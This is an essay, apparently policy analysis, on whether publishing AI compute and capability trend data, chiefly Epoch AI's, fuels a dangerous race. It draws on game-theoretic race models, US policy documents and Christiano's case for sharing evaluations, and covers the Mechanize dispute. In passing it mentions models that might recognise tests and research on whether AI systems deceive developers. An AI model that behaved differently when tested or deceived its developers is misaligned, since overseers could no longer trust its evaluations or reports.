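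If the capabilities are 1.4 and 1.0, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. If each team knew only its own capability, the leader would choose 0.7, with a 30% risk. But if the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1, the gap is more than 1 and the leader can be completely safe. If it knew only its own capability, it would choose 0.6, with a 40% risk, because it wouldn't know how weak its rival was.

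The table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge in the first case and better in the second, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less. With five teams, whether knowledge is public or private makes almost no difference, and the number of competitors matters much more. This weakens the objection for AI companies, since Epoch counts five developers with very large computing resources.

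Estimates of rivals' compute would move teams from the middle column of the table towards the last one. Other trend research may have moved them from the first column to the middle one, a step that adds risk in every row. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to having no information, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A chart of capability against compute helps a developer work out what it can achieve with its resources. Leading developers could also learn this from their own training runs, so outside researchers are responsible for only part of the added risk.

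### When shared information makes a race safer

In that model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a lead in performance only improves a state's chances:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

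When m is low, a state gains very little by cutting corners on safety, and public information mostly helps by showing weak states that they are too far behind to compete. When m is high, two states that know they are close can each expect a small cut in safety to decide the race. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information below an m of about 6 and more dangerous above it. The difference can be small. If the better performer always wins, the earlier formulas give a risk of about 49% with either public or private information, for the same enmity and µ.

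In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, as in the earlier one, states that know nothing about anyone's capability are never more dangerous than states that know only their own, so learning more does not always reduce the danger. They also expect public knowledge to be safer early in a field's development, when progress is uncertain, and private knowledge to be safer near the end of a race. If that is right, publishing detailed comparisons of AI developers was probably less risky in 2022 than it is now.

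The paper illustrates the model with historical examples. The Soviet Union publicly showed its ability by launching the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The American government, which had given its own programme little urgency, launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had six by 1990, without setting off a race. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but knew how far behind the nuclear powers they were, and chose not to compete.

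The historical cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because each was picked to represent a different combination of a large or small gap with public or private information. South Africa is also an awkward example to follow, because the secrecy that avoided a race also kept other governments from seeing how far the programme had gone and responding more strongly.

### How well the models describe trend data

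Public information is exact in both models, but real trend data contain large errors. The ranges of plausible scores at the top of Epoch's December 2025 table overlap: 152 to 158 for Gemini 3 Pro, 149 to 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 147 to 153 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A reader of that table can't be sure which company was ahead. This uncertainty probably puts developers somewhere between the private and public conditions.

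Errors in one direction are more worrying than random ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety. The public estimates of Anthropic's training compute turned out to be too high.

Trend data are open to everyone, as in the public condition. But large developers already know a good deal about each other, as the OpenAI memo shows, so publication has a smaller effect than the difference between two columns of the table. The states that race hardest also have intelligence agencies that can gather such information.

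The models leave out much of what critics fear. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat each state's budget, and its decision to enter the race, as fixed, so their results cover states that cut safety but not a government that starts a new AI programme or a company that buys more chips after seeing a chart. Their basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, although any AI developer could cause a serious accident long before anyone has won. When they let the loser's safety matter as well, the risk rose in all three information conditions.

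Decisiveness may be the most important link between these models and trend research. In the models it is fixed and known to everyone, but it is expected to be high when people clearly understand how effort turns into success. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and the American government then greatly increased funding for the project.

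A chart showing capability rising steadily with compute could give developers similar confidence. In the model with private information, a more decisive race is always more dangerous unless the risk is zero. A general chart that names no company could therefore do more harm than a ranking of companies, and publishing only industry totals would reduce the danger less than it seems to. The December 2026 disclosure works against that confidence, because it showed that Anthropic had advanced the frontier with less compute than outsiders thought necessary. A rival might respond by buying fewer chips, or by assigning more people to improve algorithms.

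### What American officials cite

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whose main title is *Winning the Race*, describes a race for global dominance in AI and states that the United States leads in data-centre construction, computing hardware and models. The trend it calls "troubling" is that American electricity capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. Its many recommendations include faster permits, federal land for data centres and stricter enforcement of export controls.

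None of the plan's 30 footnotes cites research on compute or capability trends. They mostly cite executive orders, laws and government publications. This is only weak evidence that trend research had no influence, because the plan cites hardly any research and gives no source for its claim of American leadership. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) reports that the plan drew on more than 10,000 public comments, and some of those could have quoted Epoch.

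The White House's plan would also have defence and intelligence officials regularly compare how the United States, its competitors and its adversaries use AI for national security. Intelligence agencies and other offices would collect information on foreign frontier projects. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess American and foreign systems and "the state of international AI competition". If the government carries this out, it will have much of the comparison even if no one publishes one.

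Reports to Congress use similar language. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, said that everyone seemed to be heading towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as people, and that it was critical for the United States to move first. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commission's next annual report urged a large programme to keep ahead of China in quantum technology and AI. The case made in the quoted passage rests on what the leader would gain, such as control of the encryption that protects the digital economy, and includes no figures on compute.

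The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models reduce the computing power a country needs to use AI, so China could gain an advantage from its factories' data even if American controls on training compute succeed. A large American lead in chips evidently doesn't end the argument for racing, because officials can point to another input in which China is ahead or catching up.

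Talk of an AI race also predates Epoch's data. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's statement in 2017, five years before Epoch was founded, that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world".

Some official comparisons use Epoch AI's work. Epoch lists a US Federal Reserve note, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, among the publications that mentioned it in 2025. In January 2026 Epoch was also seeking funding to extend its satellite tracking of data centres to China and to identify bottlenecks in building chips and data centres. Knowing these bottlenecks would help governments decide what to restrict and what to build first.

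Officials and their advisers cited compute trends more openly in the documents on California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's threshold, but neither document recommended that developers slow down. The Action Plan also bases one precaution on the American lead. It recommends that the government test American models early, because adversaries will probably soon have whatever dangerous capabilities those models have now.

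These documents come from the United States and Europe, so they don't show how Chinese officials use the figures. The American documents base the case for racing on fear of China and the expected rewards of leading. They don't cite trend data to support that case, although the data could make it more persuasive.

### The missile gap

Defenders of publication can point to a race that started from bad information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the estimates were wrong and that the Soviet Union had 4 of these missiles, compared with 40 in the United States.

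An accurate count of Soviet missiles in 1957 would have removed much of the United States' reason to hurry. Epoch's figure for Huawei's data centre at Horinger could similarly calm an official who wrongly believes that China is level with the United States. But inaccurate trend data can make a rival seem further ahead than it is, as the overestimates of Anthropic's training compute might have done for a competitor who believed them.

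Events after 1961 give this defence less support. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, at least 25 times as many as when it discovered its mistake. Similarly, fear of a German bomb drove the American atomic bomb project, which continued to take unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the project had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Once a government has committed money and staff to a programme, evidence of a rival's weakness may not be enough to stop it. If so, accurate figures on AI would do the most good before a state commits itself, and the United States has already gone a long way towards doing so.

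The missile gap is also better evidence for measuring rivals accurately than for publishing the results. The mistaken estimate was private, and the government could correct it with better intelligence. A public count might have helped voters and legislators question the build-up after 1961, but the history Emery-Xu and colleagues give doesn't show that it would have.

### Agreements to slow down

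Rivals who want to slow down together also need to know how far apart they are. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. No outside authority enforces the pact, so it lasts only while both sides prefer it to racing. When the rewards of leading are high, that requires a gap between the states that is neither too small nor too large. Presumably, a state that has almost caught up has little reason to stop, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

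Governments need some estimate of the gap to judge whether they are in that middle range, but the estimate may show that they are outside it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a reason to worry about that. In its model of when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe, a moderately hostile or weak laggard waits unless it catches up with the leader, but a very hostile laggard close behind is willing to cut corners. Publishing evidence of a close race between such states could make an agreement both more urgent and harder to reach.

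Public estimates are probably most useful at the start of negotiations, because each side can cite them without revealing its own secrets or accepting the other's figures. They are much less useful for checking compliance. If two countries agreed to cap their training runs, an outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of four wouldn't show whether one of them had exceeded the cap by 20%. Inspectors would need access to data centres and their records to determine that, just as companies that agree on pacing would need audits.

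Even if the negotiators exchanged all of these figures in confidence, countries without access to the exchange would depend on public figures to judge whether the agreement was working. Those countries would also suffer from an AI disaster.

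## How the benefit and the cost can be weighed

The defence ends with the claim that the benefit of publishing outweighs the cost. Checking that claim requires expressing both in the same unit, and the natural choice is the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. Publication lowers that probability if it leads to a better rule, but raises it if it makes powerful AI arrive sooner and leaves people less time to prepare.

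### A sum with invented numbers

The two sides of the comparison are:

benefit = chance that a useful rule depends on the data × share of the risk that the rule removes × baseline risk

cost = time by which publication speeds up AI × risk added per unit of time

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a useful rule depends on the data, the rule would remove 2% of the risk, and the baseline risk of catastrophe is 10%. The benefit is then:

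0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points

If losing a month of preparation adds 0.1 points of risk, publication breaks even when it speeds up AI by a tenth of a month, or about three days.

The 5% is a counterfactual chance, so it leaves out any rule that legislators would have written without the data.

The next table changes one input at a time. The last column assumes that publication brings AI forward by two days.

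| Numbers used | Benefit, in points | Break-even | With AI two days sooner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 0.010 | 3 days | Benefit is larger |
| 2% chance that the rule depends on the data | 0.004 | 1.2 days | Cost is larger |
| Rule removes 1% of the risk | 0.005 | 1.5 days | Cost is larger |
| Baseline risk of 5% | 0.005 | 1.5 days | Cost is larger |
| Lost month adds 0.2 points | 0.010 | 1.5 days | Cost is larger |
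| Lost month adds 0.02 points | 0.010 | 15 days | Benefit is larger |

Halving any one factor in the benefit would reverse the result, as would assuming an acceleration of four days instead of two. Reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about each of these numbers.

The row for baseline risk is slightly misleading, because someone who halves the baseline will probably also think that a lost month adds less risk. In the original example, a month of preparation removes 1% of the total risk and the rule removes 2%, so the rule is worth two months of preparation. A 5% chance of gaining two months is worth three days of preparation, whether the total risk is 1% or 50%. Two people with very different estimates of the total risk can therefore agree about publication, as long as they agree on how much the rule achieves compared with a month of preparation and how likely the data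 are to produce that benefit.

The test uses the average acceleration across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If a report has a 95% chance of not affecting investment and a 5% chance of bringing AI forward by 100 days, the average is five days, and the report fails the test even though it will probably do no harm. In the earlier example, a hypothetical 1% rise in the largest companies' spending was equivalent to making all of that spending six days sooner. Money is only one input to AI progress, so AI would arrive less than six days sooner. If it arrived three days sooner, publication would break even on the invented numbers.

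Bad data can also lead to a worse rule. Suppose that, besides the 5% chance of a useful rule, there is a 1% chance that an overestimate of training compute leads a regulator to set a threshold too high, adding as much risk as the useful rule would remove. The net benefit falls to 0.008 points and the break-even to 2.4 days. The calculation also leaves out developers who respond to a rival's figures by cutting safety work without finishing any sooner. A critic who worries mainly about racing would have to add that harm separately.

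### Why the sum differs between publications

Epoch publishes many kinds of research, which differ too much to be judged together. A forecast of how many models will exceed a threshold is useful to an official who has to hire evaluators, but almost no use to someone building a data centre. If such a forecast has a 5% chance of leading to the useful rule and brings AI forward by a tenth of a day, its benefit is 30 times its cost.

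A study of scaling bottlenecks is mainly useful to developers and investors. If such a study has a 1% chance of leading to the same rule, its benefit equals its cost when it speeds up AI by about 14 hours. If it helps the industry solve a power shortage and AI arrives three days sooner, the cost is about five times the benefit.

A defender of the study can reasonably argue that its chance of leading to a rule is higher than 1%, since a government that wants to limit AI development can use it too. At 10%, the study would break even at six days and pass the test. A company short of electricity is certainly looking for more, but the chance of a rule depends largely on whether any government is looking for something to control when the study appears.

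Benchmarks are harder to classify. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch accepted because it expected a hard test to show the public how well AI can reason, but such a test also helps a developer see which changes to its training work. OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems, and Epoch told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. Epoch later called that a mistake and promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give companies equal access. Equal access is fairer to OpenAI's rivals and makes the published scores easier to trust, but it may speed up AI development more because every developer can use the test.

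Sevilla has acknowledged that some of Epoch's work, including FrontierMath and a paper on training models across several sites, plausibly speeds up AI development. He thinks better public evidence justifies this. A funder who disagrees could pay for the threshold counts and leave the bottleneck studies to industry.

### Christiano's argument for sharing

Paul Christiano made the best-known attempt to weigh these effects in July 2023, when he ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. He was writing about tests of what language models can do, not about compute trends, but the dilemma is the same. He thought that publishing the results would significantly reduce the risk from AI, even though it might increase investment in AI.

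Christiano argued that understanding AI better is beneficial because people make dangerous mistakes when they underestimate it. A developer that thinks its model is harmless will spend too little on protecting it from theft, and may wrongly assume that the model can't recognise a test. Governments react mainly to what AI systems can visibly do. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

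He expected the effect on speed to be smaller. The people developing AI work with the models every day, so they learn little from a published test, while legislators and outside scientists learn a lot. Extra investor enthusiasm also speeds progress less once chips and trained researchers are scarce. He put the benefits at five to ten times the costs, which he called a wild guess.

Even if Christiano is right about the total, each organisation contributes only part of it. Suppose a much better public understanding of AI would cut a 10% risk by a fifth, or 2 percentage points. If Epoch supplies a hundredth of that improvement, its share is 0.02 points, enough to offset six days of acceleration in the earlier example. If it supplies a thousandth, its share offsets about 14 hours.

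His most original argument is that some of the lost time comes back. Investors who spend early use up easy improvements that would otherwise have allowed a sudden jump later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents, meaning systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, would return half a day later on, and he was open to estimates from zero to 0.9 of a day. He also thought that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, because researchers can study real dangers and governments are paying attention. The net cost of one day of acceleration, in present days, is then:

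1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0

With those figures, the acceleration adds no risk, so publication passes the test regardless of its effect on investment. If no time is regained, the full added risk remains. If 0.9 of a day is regained, speeding up AI now reduces the risk.

This argument suits research on AI agents better than research on compute. Christiano himself thought that the effect is well below zero for more or better computing hardware, which presumably keeps speeding up AI for years. If a day gained through such hardware loses another half a day later, the net loss is two present days instead of none, and the break-even in the original example falls to a day and a half. A study that persuades investors to build chip factories could speed up AI in this way.

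Some of Christiano's readers doubted that any of the time lost to early investment is regained later. Early investment also trains engineers and creates companies that can make faster use of the next model. Christiano had considered this kind of momentum and thought the evidence from the previous ten years was against it, but he did not analyze it in detail.

He also argued that agents built from steps a person can read are an unusually safe form of AI. Critics replied that developers would soon train agents directly on complicated tasks, which makes their reasoning harder to check. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of how companies train their models, so the critics seem to have been right about where training was heading. The case for sharing test results still holds, because it depends mostly on what legislators and developers learn from them.

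Another worry was that companies would compete for the best score on a published test of dangerous abilities. Christiano's colleagues reduced that risk by reporting how many of the agents they tested had completed each task, without giving each agent's results. Readers could see what AI was able to do but could not easily tell which company was ahead. Epoch could do the same with some of its comparisons of developers.

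A more basic objection is that nobody has a workable plan for responding when a test shows that a model is dangerous. If so, a rule removes almost none of the risk, and better data can't change that. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2023, because companies and legislators are discussing specific limits on the pace of development. But the later days that Christiano considers more valuable may also have begun. If losing a month in 2026 does twice as much harm as it did in 2023, the same publication has to do twice as much good to be worthwhile.

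In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked 47 experienced people who worked full time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI about the same trade-off. She was planning to offer grants for better measurements of what language models can do, and told them that she expected this work to make powerful AI arrive sooner but still thought it worthwhile. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Eleven of them had described their first reaction as torn.

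The survey shows that concern about AI risk doesn't usually lead specialists to oppose measurement. It is weaker evidence that they were right not to oppose it. Cotra, a funder, chose whom to ask, and she had already said what she wanted to do before they replied. A third of them didn't reply, and the replies she received weren't anonymous. She disclosed that she is married to Christiano, and she barred his organisation's evaluations team from applying for the grants.

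### People who want AI sooner

The discussion so far has assumed that faster AI is harmful. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and raise incomes will count a month's delay as a loss, and may accept some extra risk to avoid it. In the invented example, a person who would accept 0.1 points of risk to have advanced AI a month earlier sees no net harm in the acceleration. A person who would accept 0.2 points counts the spillover as a benefit. Neither view depends on premise 5, the claim that investors would have spent about as much anyway.

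Sevilla is closer to this group than most people who work on AI risk are. In April 2025 he wrote that on balance he supported faster development, so that people could benefit earlier, and he put the chance that AI will be net bad for humans at 15%. He mentioned his older relatives, for whom it could matter a great deal whether rapid growth comes in 10 years or 20, and he called this motive selfish. He has described his beliefs as brittle and said there is a limit to the risk he would accept.

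He gave a rough idea of the trade he has in mind when he said he would refuse to delay AI by 100 years even if that cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knows would be dead by then. This implies that he values getting AI a month sooner at more than about 0.012 percentage points of risk (14 points divided by 1,200 months). In the invented example, a month of acceleration adds 0.1 points, over eight times as much, so his answer alone doesn't show that he would accept it. He added that he didn't think anyone was facing the 100-year choice.

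Part of this disagreement is about whose interests count, which better estimates of Epoch's effect on investment can't settle. Most of the people who would gain from an earlier cure are alive now, while a catastrophe would also prevent future generations from being born. Someone who gives those future people equal weight will accept very little risk for the sake of speed.

Many people outside the field also think AI is moving too fast. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reports the result of a YouGov poll published by *The Economist*. The result suggests that most Americans would see acceleration as a drawback, although the poll doesn't measure how much they would give up to prevent it. A government that wants to represent them has more reason than Sevilla to worry about spillovers.

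### Epoch's neutrality

In 2025, people on online forums about AI risk argued over Epoch's declared neutrality on whether advancing AI is good. The critics believed, like many readers of those forums, that nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI safe, so time is precious. In their view, Epoch was telling investors that AI could bring enormous economic gains and which obstacles to remove, and was building tests that developers could use to improve their models. Its podcast could discuss AI replacing workers within 5 to 10 years without mentioning that AI might be dangerous, which might lead listeners to conclude that well-informed people aren't worried.

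Sevilla replied that Epoch's managers had chosen not to talk publicly about the risks. They disagreed among themselves, thought the evidence fell short of their usual standard, and didn't want to alienate people who are sceptical of AI risk. The last reason is awkward for Epoch AI, which promises to report its data without fitting them to a narrative. Avoiding a subject can leave readers with a one-sided picture, even if none of the data are distorted.

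Defenders answered that the podcast's audience already knows the arguments about risk, and that plenty of other experts make them loudly. Sevilla also noted that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes dangerously fast, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* both rely heavily on Epoch's work, though he disagrees with both. If Epoch had slanted its figures or held back the exciting ones, sceptics would have had a good reason to ignore the arguments built on them.

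Some of Epoch's supporters had hoped that it would gain influence first and speak about the dangers of AI later. Sevilla rejected that plan and told them to expect Epoch to discuss risk about as much as before. This was honest, and it probably protects Epoch's reputation with people who distrust the AI safety movement.

Neutrality affects both sides of the earlier sum. It raises the chance that a useful rule will depend on the data, because legislators who disagree about AI can accept the same figures. But an organisation that is neutral about speed also gives no weight to the harm from acceleration when it chooses its projects, so it will sometimes publish a study that a funder worried about AI risk would have wanted to stop. That funder can't rely on Epoch to weigh the benefit against the harm and has to do it before giving money.

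### Mechanize

The dispute became much more heated in April 2025, when Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's co-founder and associate director, left with three other employees to create Mechanize. His co-founders at Mechanize included Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. The company makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data that developers can use to teach AI systems to do people's jobs. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’*, Besiroglu told *The New York Times* that the founders wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible".

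According to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*, Besiroglu estimated the possible market by adding up wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and more than $60 trillion worldwide. Epoch had used wages in much the same way in its GATE model a month earlier. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, expressed "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch but thought automating most labour would be a huge loss for most people. Dyos (2025) described the wider reaction in *Fortune*'s *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

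The most serious charge was that money given for AI safety had ended up serving the opposite purpose. Epoch's donors included Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who want to reduce the risks of AI. Their money had supported the founders while they learned how AI was progressing and built their reputations. Critics compared the founders to a lawyer who gains several years of experience at an environmental charity and then joins a timber company. They also feared that people who worry about AI would lose trust, and find it harder to keep speaking openly to forecasters and hiring some who disagree with them, if a colleague may use what he learns to start a company that speeds up AI.

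Matthew Barnett replied that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI down. He said Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and had no plans to make meaningful use of the benchmarks, datasets or tools he had worked on before. One critic thought the word "meaningful" could still allow a lot of use, but nobody produced evidence that the company had taken anything. Another critic withdrew the claim that Epoch's funders had been paying to slow AI, and wrote instead that the funders wanted to understand AI progress to make AI safer.

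The founders' opinions weren't secret either. *aog's Shortform*, a forum thread, describes Epoch as an intellectual scene of its own, with beliefs that include long timelines, and Barnett as the person who had written most about those beliefs in public. A donor could have read this before giving. Earlier donors had less warning, since Epoch was already raising money in early 2023 to cover its costs until September 2025, and Sevilla says his own views became more sceptical of the risks over time.

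A rule against using knowledge in ways a former employer would dislike would also apply to people who left OpenAI because they thought it was reckless and who now use what they learned there to argue for regulation, which the critics would not want. A narrower rule, such as a waiting period before staff join or found an AI developer, would avoid this, and many governments have similar rules for officials. But a waiting period would also put off some of the sceptics a forecasting group needs to keep its forecasts unbiased.

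Mechanize counts mostly against Epoch having employed and trained the people who founded it, and only slightly against publishing compute trends. The founders would have gained much of the same experience if Epoch had sent every report to governments in confidence. The company is therefore largely irrelevant to whether a chart should be published, but it matters to a funder deciding whether to support Epoch. The funder should also consider Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch co-founder, who left to create Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers.

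It is uncertain how much Mechanize will speed up AI. Many start-ups are trying to automate work, and the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose doubted that Mechanize's training method would succeed in jobs where results are hard to measure. A 5% chance that the company brings powerful AI forward by 20 days would mean an expected speed-up of one day, a third of the break-even in the original example. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) evidently still thought Epoch worth supporting, since it made its October 2026 grant 18 months after the founders announced Mechanize.
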